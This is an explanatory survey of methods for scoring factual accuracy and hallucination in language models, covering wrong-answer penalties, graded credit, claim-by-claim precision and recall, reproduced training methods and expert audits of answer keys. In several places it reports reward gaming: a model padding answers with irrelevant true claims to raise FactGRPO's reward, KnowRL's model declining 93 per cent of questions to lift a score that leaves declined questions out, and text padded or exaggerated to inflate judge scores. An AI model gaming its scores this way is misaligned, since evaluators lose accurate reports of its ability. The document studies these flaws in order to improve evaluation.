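Plain accuracy sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so even a wild guess is better than declining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two models with the same knowledge. One declines when it is unsure and never makes anything up, while the other always guesses and gets higher accuracy. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. His birthday is in autumn, but "sometime in autumn" would also have scored zero, and unlike a guessed date, it had no chance of being marked correct.

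The researchers argue that this is one reason language models still make things up, because developers choose training methods and models partly by their scores on such tests. A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark answers only as right or wrong. It proposes "open rubrics", in which each question includes the number of points lost for a wrong answer or earned for declining. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline when the penalty is large.

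Researchers tested stated scoring rubrics on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers, it improved every model's score. The improvement at a penalty of 0 is less surprising, because in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

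All four models were overconfident even when given the rules. With penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the error-reducing method were below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward a developer for adopting the method, but not that models trained with such rubrics would make fewer things up.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a test around a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell models to decline unless they are confident. A grading model sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the index is

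100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The "partially correct" grade is for accurate answers that lack some detail. For a question about the energy content of a type of coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. But a partially correct answer adds nothing to the index, so "25" scores the same as a refusal. The definitions suggest that "24.7" would lose a point because it contradicts the reference answer, even though it is closer to that answer than "25" is.

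Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39 per cent against 36). Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

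Claude Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its index of 46 means it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. This rate and its index imply that it answered about 59 per cent of all questions correctly and 5 per cent incorrectly. The two models would tie at a penalty of about 0.54 per wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants an answer whenever it has more than roughly a one-in-three chance of being right, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who wants more certainty.

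Kalai and colleagues complained that tests for made-up answers rarely count towards the main rankings. Artificial Analysis now includes such a test, AA-Omniscience, in its overall Intelligence Index. According to a breakdown by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the test makes up 10 per cent of the index and avoiding wrong answers makes up 5 per cent.

### Credit for less specific answers

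With a penalty for wrong answers, giving "1961" as Obama's date of birth scores higher than a wrong date, but no higher than "I don't know". Yona and colleagues' GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels") solves this by giving each question an ordered list of acceptable answers, which here could be "4 August 1961", "August 1961" and "1961". An answer is accurate if it matches any entry, and more informative if it matches one nearer the top.

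To combine the two into one score, an evaluator must decide how many points each level earns. Suppose the full date earns 1 point, the correct year earns w, and a wrong date earns nothing. A model with a credence of d in its best guess at the date and y in the year should give the date only if d is greater than w × y. If w is 0.5 and the model is 95 per cent sure of the year and 40 per cent sure of the date, it should give the year, with an expected score of 0.475 instead of 0.4. If w is 0.3, it should give the date. The weight works like the threshold t, because "I don't know" is in effect the least specific answer, equivalent to saying that Obama was born on some date, which is certain to be true.

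Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turn this idea into a method for rewriting answers until they are likely to be true. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add others in order of their similarity to it. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, for example, 2019 comes before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.
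3. At several points along the way, have a language model write a claim that fits the answers included so far and excludes the rest.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover for the error rate to stay below a chosen limit.

The first answer for the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman was Kyiv, which is wrong. The next, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Removing "central or eastern" made it correct.

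With this method Llama 3 8B, a small model, got a higher share of SimpleQA answers right than GPT-4o. This doesn't mean that it knew more, because Jiang and colleagues changed the grading instructions to accept less specific answers, while GPT-4o's 38 per cent came from the original, stricter test. The rewritten claims also became steadily less informative as accuracy rose, as measured by how unlikely each claim was given only the question. A fairer comparison is between rewriting and declining to answer, since both methods used the same samples from the same model. On SimpleQA, rewriting every answer gave much better accuracy than answering only the questions on which the samples agreed most.

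The limit on errors applies to a whole set of questions similar to those in the fourth step, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular claim is true. The third step can also go wrong. One of the researchers checked 53 of the written claims against the sampled answers. Of the answers the researcher judged to fit a claim, 19 per cent were not ones the claim was supposed to cover.

### Numerical closeness

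The simplest way to give credit for a close number is to set a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, "25" and "24.7" are both correct for the coke question, and "28.0", which is 13 per cent too high, is not. Tolerances are easy to explain, but they only move the sharp boundary between right and wrong, so an answer 4.9 per cent off gets full marks and one 5.1 per cent off gets none.

A score can instead use the size of the error. For quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, the log-ratio error is often more suitable than the plain difference:

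log-ratio error = |log₁₀(answer / true value)|

The log-ratio error is 1 for an answer that is ten times too large and for one that is ten times too small. Percentage error treats them differently, because an underestimate can be at most 100 per cent off, while an overestimate has no limit. The logarithm also keeps one absurd answer from dominating a test. If the true number of planets is eight, "nine" has a log-ratio error of 0.05 and "nine billion" has a log-ratio error of 9.05, instead of an absolute error of almost nine billion.

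The log-ratio doesn't work for zero or negative numbers, and it makes little sense for calendar years. Dating Obama's birth to 1861 instead of 1961 gives an error of only 0.02, because the calendar's starting point has nothing to do with his age. The difference in days or years is a better measure for modern dates. For prehistoric dates, an evaluator can take the ratio of the two dates, each measured in years before the present.

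The scoring method affects which answer a model should give. For the historian's undated letter, the answer with the smallest expected error is 1891, the median of the historian's credences. If only an exact match counts, the best answer is 1890, the most likely year. With a tolerance of one year, 1890 and 1891 are equally good.

### One birth date under each scheme

Suppose that, when asked when Obama was born, model A answers "5 August 1961" and model B answers "1961". The table shows how each scheme would score them. In the last two rows, "1961" counts as a credence spread evenly over the days of that year.

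| Scheme | Model A: "5 August 1961" | Model B: "1961" | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| TruthfulQA's truth score | 0 | 1 | B |
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Not attempted | B |
| Penalty with a threshold of 0.75 | −3 | 0 | B |
| AA-Omniscience | −1 | 0 | B |
| Ordered list, half credit for the year | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Tolerance of seven days | 1 | 0 | A |
| Average distance | 1 day | 94 days | A |
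| Continuous ranked probability score | 1 day | 33 days | A |

Model B scores higher when answers are graded on whether they are true, and model A scores higher when they are graded on how close they are to the correct answer. Over many questions, A would probably also score higher on accuracy, because a model that always gives a full date will sometimes be exactly right.

A's advantage depends on its error being small. If A had made up the day and month, as ChatGPT did for Mark Bils, it might have answered "4 February 1961", which is 181 days off. B would then win on both measures of distance, and the two would tie on the tolerance.

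The answer "5 August" is harmful for someone planning a birthday party, because nothing about it suggests that the day might be wrong. A historian checking whether Obama was born before the Berlin Wall went up on 13 August 1961 would get the right result from model A and no result from model B.

### Fact-checkers' verdicts

Human fact-checkers often use graded verdicts. The American site PolitiFact rates politicians' claims on six levels: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. A claim can be rated Half True because its figure is somewhat off, or because the figure is exact but the speaker left out something important. As with TruthfulQA's scores, the verdict alone doesn't show which reason applies.

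The levels have an order but no natural spacing, so averaging them requires choosing a number for each. TruthfulQA's labels include "mostly true" (0.9), "mixed true/false" (0.1) and "false" (0). On this scale, a model with two mixed answers averages 0.1, while a model with one true answer and one false answer averages 0.5. If "mixed" were worth 0.5, the two models would tie.

Finer grades also give evaluators more to disagree about. Lin and colleagues expected people to differ over whether an answer was "true", "mostly true" or a "qualified truth", so their main results only split scores at 0.5. With that split, they estimated that readers would disagree with 2 to 6 per cent of their verdicts. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that their automatic grader had sorted into SimpleQA's three grades, and disagreed with only two. These rates don't apply to a six-level scale, where two careful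 people could choose neighboring levels every time and never agree exactly. A study that uses such a scale should therefore report how far apart the verdicts are as well as how often they match.

### Scoring text so that honesty pays

Some answers, such as a review of a student's proof, don't fit a list of dates or a number line. Evaluators now often use a language model to compare such an answer with a reference and score it. This can reward bluffing, because a comment the writer made up may happen to match the reference.

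*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) converts text into a form that a proper scoring rule can score. In the paper's application, students review one another's homework, and the instructor's reviews serve as the reference. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". For each point, it then determines whether a student's review agrees with it, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The score treats silence as a belief equal to the base rate, which is the share of all submissions for which the point is true.

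The table shows one rule of this kind, the V-shaped scoring rule, for a point that is true of 80 per cent of submissions.

| What the review says | Score if the base case is correct | Score if it is wrong | Expected score without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base case is correct | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The base case is wrong | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof scores 0.5 on average whatever they write, so making up a comment gains nothing. A student who checks it gets 0.625 for correctly confirming the base case and 1 for finding a mistake, which is rarer and harder to guess. Lu and colleagues adjust the scores for each point to match the instructor's marks as closely as possible, but consider only proper scoring rules.

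The method assumes that a reviewer either knows whether a point is true or has no information beyond the base rate. A reviewer who is 90 per cent sure that the base case is correct scores best by stating it flatly, so the method doesn't encourage them to express their doubt. It also needs a base rate for each point, which is available for homework because many students solve the same problem, but not for a set of unrelated factual questions.

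In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people or models could game various scores for text. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In some tests they removed information, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the score fell. In others they added empty filler, changed the style or exaggerated every claim, and checked whether the score rose. Scores from a language-model judge agreed best with human ratings, but these tricks could raise them.

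Scores based on mutual information were harder to manipulate. Mutual information measures how much knowing one text helps to predict another, and rewriting an answer can't increase it unless the writer has new information about the reference. The best version compared texts statement by statement. But mutual information doesn't measure truth. In theory, reversing every verdict in an answer would leave its mutual information unchanged, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

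## Scoring long answers claim by claim

Lu and colleagues scored homework reviews by splitting the instructor's comments into points and checking each one. Evaluators do something similar with a model's biographies, explanations and research reports, since a single verdict on a page of text would nearly always be "partly right". They usually follow four steps:

1. Extract the claims. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, each of which carries one piece of information and makes sense by itself. "She moved there in 1891" becomes "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891".
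2. Retrieve evidence. A program looks for text about each claim in a source such as Wikipedia or a search engine.
3. Label the claims. A language model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports each claim.
4. Aggregate. The evaluator combines the labels into a score for the answer, and usually averages the scores of many answers.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Its score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how later versions changed the steps. FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies, so Jerry Wei and colleagues designed SAFE (2024) for other subjects as well. SAFE adds a step that replaces vague references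 such as "she" with names, and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question.

Yixiao Song and colleagues argued that the relevance step also removed many claims worth checking, and their VeriScore (2024) leaves that step out. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses neighboring sentences to work out what each claim refers to, so it doesn't need SAFE's rewriting step.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

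Precision alone favors short answers, because a model that writes one safe sentence can get full marks. Evaluators therefore combine it with factual recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer contains. This requires knowing how many relevant facts there are. The usual shortcut is to choose an expected number, K. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S/T

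recall at K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall)

If an answer makes 28 claims and the evidence supports 12 of them, its precision is 0.43. With K set to 20, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.50. With K set to 40, recall falls to 0.30 and F1 to about 0.35.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). This has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score and the same loophole. At K = 20, adding any claim with more than a 25 per cent chance of being supported raises the expected score. Once S passes K, recall can't rise further, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

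Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues tried several groups of models on the same set of biographies. K was 5 when the group included five versions of a model that gives one-word answers, and 29 when a single model was scored alone. One model's unchanged biographies had an F1 of 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.

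That model averaged 27.6 claims per biography, 12.0 of them supported, almost the same as in the example. Yet its F1@20 was 0.37 instead of 0.50, because the researchers scored each biography separately and then averaged the scores. Suppose one answer has 24 supported claims out of 28 and another has none out of 28. Their scores are 0.92 and 0, which average 0.46, but applying the formula to their average counts gives 0.50. Two studies that average in different ways can therefore report different scores from identical labels.

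### Which facts matter

K is only a number, so twelve minor facts get the same recall as twelve major ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace it with a list of facts the answer should contain. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and add them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance.

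weighted recall = importance of the facts the answer covers / importance of all the facts on the list

Suppose the list for Barack Obama has three facts. The judge gives his presidency 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, his date of birth 5 and 4, and his dog Bo 2 and 1. If relevance and salience count equally, the facts' importance scores are 2, 1.75 and 0.25. An answer that mentions the presidency and the date of birth has a weighted recall of 0.94, and one that mentions the presidency and the dog has 0.56. If all three facts counted equally, both answers would get 0.67.

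The salience and relevance ratings overlap more than the paper suggests. Its instructions to the judge define salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to what relevance measures.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that the models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and for LongForm, a varied set of prompts. It holds less clearly for LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the longest answers, had a recall of 44 per cent and a precision of 29 per cent.

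Importance also affects how much an error matters. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, compare two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. One correctly names the Zhuang, but gives their population as over 18 million where the reference has over 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has four claims with one marked wrong, so both get a precision of 0.75, although the second fails to answer the question. (The first answer's "error" is also true, since a population of over 19 million is over 18 million.)

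Ning and colleagues give important claims more weight, and their weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgments. Judging by the p-value of 0.036, they calculated this correlation from only nine data points, one for each model they tested, so the estimate is rough.

### Probabilities instead of labels

Retrieved passages sometimes contradict each other, and a single label for a claim doesn't show the conflict. FactReasoner (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gives each claim a probability of being true. Each claim starts at 0.5, and each passage from a reliable source starts at a high value such as 0.99. A language model estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The program uses these estimates to weight every combination of true and false values for the claims and passages, then sums the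 weights to calculate each claim's probability.

In one of the paper's examples, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. For the supporting passage, the weight is 0.8 unless the passage is true and the claim is false, in which case it is 0.2. For the contradicting passage, the weight is 0.9 unless both are true, in which case it is 0.1. Adding up the cases in which each passage is true or false gives

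claim true: (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.086

claim false: (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.185

The probability that the claim is true is 0.086/(0.086 + 0.185), or 0.32. In the example, adding a third passage that contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim raises the probability to 0.59.

Marinescu and colleagues report that FactReasoner correctly identified considerably more supported claims than methods that ask a model for a label. But to compute precision, they count every claim with a probability above 0.5 as supported, which discards most of the extra information in the probabilities. Ten claims at 0.59 count as ten supported claims, though the probabilities imply that about six are true. Adding up the probabilities instead would give the expected number of true claims.

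They also propose a score that uses the probabilities directly. It averages −P log P over the claims, where P is now a claim's probability, and lower scores are supposed to mean a more truthful answer. But the score approaches zero both when every claim is certainly true and when every claim is certainly false, although the paper says it is infinite in the second case. With base-10 logarithms, an answer whose claims all have a probability of 0.01 scores 0.020, slightly better than the 0.021 for an answer whose claims are all at 0.95.

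*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities to correct answers. It labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5, where the evidence favors neither side. A claim at 0.49 therefore counts as false, though the evidence against it is negligible. A language model then rewrites the answer, correcting the false claims and leaving out the unverified ones. Part of any gain in precision therefore comes from deleting claims that might be true.

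### Splitting a sentence

Evaluators have to decide where a claim begins and ends before they can label it. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine" is correct except for the second prize, which was in chemistry.

| How the sentence is divided | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birth; prizes | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
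| Birthplace; birth year; physics prize; medicine prize | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

Dividing a sentence into more claims doesn't always raise its score. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii on 5 September 1962" has the right place but the wrong day, month and year. Its precision is 0.50 if the date is one claim and 0.25 if the date is three. This sentence and the one about Curie score the same when divided coarsely, but the Curie sentence scores three times as high when both are divided finely. As Miller argued about the weather, the number of errors depends on the terms of the description.

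How an extractor divides an answer into claims also affects recall. If it splits each of the 28 claims in the earlier example into two claims that keep the original label, S becomes 24 and T becomes 56. Precision stays at 0.43, but F1@20 rises from 0.50 to 0.60 because S now exceeds K. An evaluator who changes the extractor must therefore choose K again.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, avoid the choice by labelling whole sentences, partly because automatic extraction makes mistakes. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. This is easy to apply, but a sentence with nine correct details and one wrong one gets the same label as one that is entirely made up. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes a compromise that scores each claim against the sources it cites, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial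 support and −1 for no support. When these scores are averaged, every partly supported claim counts the same, however much of it the source supports.

Automatic extractors don't divide text consistently. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore also extracted entries that weren't claims, such as bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, and labelled them supported. It extracted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice from another biography, with slightly different wording, and counted both as supported.

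### "Not supported" does not mean "false"

A claim labeled unsupported may be false, true but absent from the source, in the source but missed by the search, or in the search results but missed by the model that assigns the label. Precision does not distinguish between these four cases. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research reports for businesses, labels a statement "unfactual" if it has no citation, so even a well-known fact without one would count against the report.

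Jafari and colleagues label contradicted claims separately from claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The second group was the largest for every model and every set of prompts. The highest precision that any model reached on biographies was 14 per cent, but many of the other claims may have gone beyond what the documents covered rather than being wrong. The documents for a biography yielded only 11.4 reference facts on average, while the models made between 2.5 and 3.3 claims per fact.

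With three labels, an evaluator can report a range. If the evidence supports 12 of 28 claims, contradicts 4 and leaves 12 open, then between 43 and 86 per cent of the claims are true, as long as the labels are correct. A precision score of 43 per cent gives only the lower end of that range.

Amatya and colleagues measured how much precision depends on the source used to check claims. They checked claims from biographies against ten web search results each, then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about twenty points lower for every model that wrote long answers, falling from 0.351 to 0.140 for the model without extra training. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. This suggests that Wikipedia lacked the information rather than contradicted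 the web results. The search method may also explain some of the drop, since the Wikipedia check used a keyword search over 25-word passages.

The change also affected the ranking. Two of the trained models went from slightly below the untrained one to above it.

To test VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing them. They read up to ten search results for each claim and had to ignore their own knowledge. Where the two agreed, their verdict matched VeriScore's on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. So about a third of these rejected claims had support in the search results. Any true claims without such support would add to the number wrongly rejected.

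If these rates held for all claims, the model with 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 would really have about 17, raising its supported share from 43 to 62 per cent. This estimate is rough. The researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so the sample doesn't match a typical answer. They also agreed on only 78 per cent of the claims they could compare, and the 97 and 65 per cent figures exclude the harder cases they disagreed about.

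### Five training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues ran these checks as part of a larger project. Five research groups had published methods for training models to be more factual, and each reported gains, but they used different models, questions and scores. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt each method in its original setting, they could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

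- FLAME trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, then on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision. Its advantage over standard training on biographies was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The claim that the training costs nothing in helpfulness did not hold up. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to those from standard training in 38 per cent of comparisons, not the published 51.
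- FactAlign favors answers whose F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also scores individual sentences. The model that its developers released was 2.7 points better than its starting point. A smaller model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without some of the original data, became 2.6 points worse.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with a chance p of being right expects 3p − 1 from answering, so it should decline whenever p is below two thirds. The released model's SimpleQA score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, but this score leaves out declined questions. The share of those rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.
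- FactGRPO rewards precision, the number of supported claims and, to a small extent, relevance. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, but with only about a tenth of the original training.
- FAITH estimates whether a model knows the answer and adds the estimate to the prompt. The gain from its final training stage averaged 0.33 points instead of the published 1.20. Because an earlier stage uses very short answers, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

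The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results the same way. The table gives the results for about 490 biographies. The last two columns come from a second scoring, in which a language model filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt.

| Training | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
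| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes only about half a claim per biography. Apart from that, the only statistically significant gain is FactGRPO's increase of 0.017 in filtered F1@20, which is no longer significant when K is 23 instead of 20. On SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and a set of general factual instructions called Alpaca-Fact, no method improved significantly on the original model. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25.

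Changes to the scoring had larger effects than that gain. All the figures below are for biographies, and every row except the first comes from rescoring the untrained model's answers.

| Change | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with FactGRPO | F1@20, filtered | 0.325 | 0.342 |
| Raise K from 20 to 29 | F1@K | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| Lower K from 20 to 5 | F1@K | 0.371 | 0.442 |
| Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision | 0.351 | 0.283 |
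| Use Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision | 0.351 | 0.140 |

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that wrote long answers. About two fifths of those answers contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. For example, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. These claims are true, so the answer earned 0.93 on the precision part of FactGRPO's reward. In general, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, so a model could increase it by padding its answers.

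The filter often removes relevant claims. In the audit of 300 claims, it was correct on 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed, again counting only the claims on which the two researchers agreed. The real drop in precision is therefore probably smaller than 4 to 15 points. Song and colleagues removed the relevance step from VeriScore because it discarded too much, and the audit supports their complaint. But without such a step, a model can get credit for true claims that don't address the question.

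The comparison doesn't show that the training methods fail at full scale, because it used one small model, trained it once with each method, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Errors in the scoring could also hide a real improvement, though the scoring did detect KnowRL's seven-point loss of precision.

### Revising the answer key

Amatya and colleagues used human judgment to test an automatic score, but people make mistakes too, especially on specialist material. Huang and colleagues, from Amazon and two universities, tested how well experts could check research reports written by AI systems. They recruited PhD-level specialists in subjects such as control theory and public health. Each specialist wrote research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

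A quarter of the sentences the experts checked had known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The experts labelled only 60.8 per cent of these test sentences correctly, even though their pay depended partly on these hidden tests.

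The paper's percentages correspond to 87 correct labels out of 143. Since 120 of the 143 sentences contained a planted error, an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84 per cent. Only 23 sentences were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they accepted. Mistakes of this kind would make an ordinary answer key overstate the reports' accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts work as auditors. In their method, audit-then-score, a fact-checking program compares its verdicts with the answer key. Where it disagrees, it must supply evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares these with the existing argument and changes the key if the new argument is stronger. The program receives a score only after this audit.

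In the first round, the program alone was right about 73 per cent of the hidden sentences, and the experts reached 80.4 per cent after reading its arguments. Those arguments led them to correct 32 labels and misled them on 4. Two more rounds with stronger programs raised accuracy to 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to a difference between the tasks. Experts labelling from scratch have to find and interpret the evidence themselves, while auditors can compare two existing arguments.

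The audits took less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the first round of labels took about two thirds of the time spent on the main test set. The number of sentences needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. The researchers estimated that final accuracy would have been 89.5 per cent if the experts had reviewed a random three quarters of the disagreements, and 76.2 per cent if they had reviewed a random quarter.

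This method can't correct an error that the key and the program share, because nothing then triggers an audit. In the first round, the experts and the program were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden sentences, and the experts corrected none of these errors. The key may also drift towards the tendencies of the programs that challenge it. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the key whenever revisions affect more than 5 per cent of its verdicts.

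Of the earlier methods, SAFE matched the revised key on only 55.9 per cent of sentences and VeriScore on 52.5 per cent. Judging by the published figures, about 61 per cent of the sentences counted as supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have scored higher than both. SAFE recognised only 41 per cent of the supported sentences and VeriScore 37 per cent. Amatya and colleagues found the same tendency to reject good claims. SAFE and VeriScore both look for short passages that confirm a claim, but a sentence in a research report often depends on details from several documents.

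The team's own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It matched the key on 83.4 per cent of sentences. Some of its advantage may come from how the team built the key, because they used DeepFact-Eval as the challenger in two of the three audit rounds and never used SAFE or VeriScore to challenge labels.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on three existing sets of checked claims, then reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the original labels and decided which was right. After this review, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6 to 94.7 per cent on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0 to 93.0 per cent on Factcheck-Bench. On the third set, ExpertQA, experts who relabelled disputed cases also often agreed with the program, but that result is less certain because the original labels came without full explanations. Reviewing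 only the disagreements can raise a program's estimated accuracy but never lower it, because cases where the program and the labels are both wrong still count as correct. A fairer estimate would also require checking a random sample of the cases where they agree.

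## Testing a whole body of beliefs

Even if an evaluator checks every sentence in a model's answers, the results depend on which questions were chosen. People tend to ask about things they already have in mind, and Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this problem availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. A high score on such questions doesn't show that the model's other beliefs are accurate. Some researchers therefore test a model on millions of facts, or extract millions of statements from it and estimate how many are true. Others train a model on an artificial world they know completely and compare the model's beliefs with that world.

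### GraphEval

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, birthplace, Hawaii). *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GraphEval, an early attempt to test models on a whole graph. The graph was DBpedia, which holds 16.9 million facts drawn from Wikipedia. GraphEval turned each triple into a sentence and made false versions by swapping in a random entity or relation. A model had to label each sentence true or false, or answer that it didn't know.

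Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the test, took about 11 seconds per question, so asking it about the whole graph would have taken six years. The researchers instead asked each model about 4,000 statements, half of them altered. They then trained a small network, the judge model, to predict the answers from a language model's internal activity. The judge model resembles a probe, but it predicts what the language model would say rather than what is true. It can cover 16.9 million statements in about 40 hours.

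A fact's correctness score is 1 if the model accepts the real sentence and rejects every altered version. The score falls in proportion to the number of altered versions the model fails to reject, and it is 0 if the model doesn't accept the real sentence. The truthfulness score doesn't penalise "I don't know".

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.965 | 0.550 | 0.516 |
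| Llama 2 13B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.056 | 0.867 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.206 | 0.657 | 0.056 |

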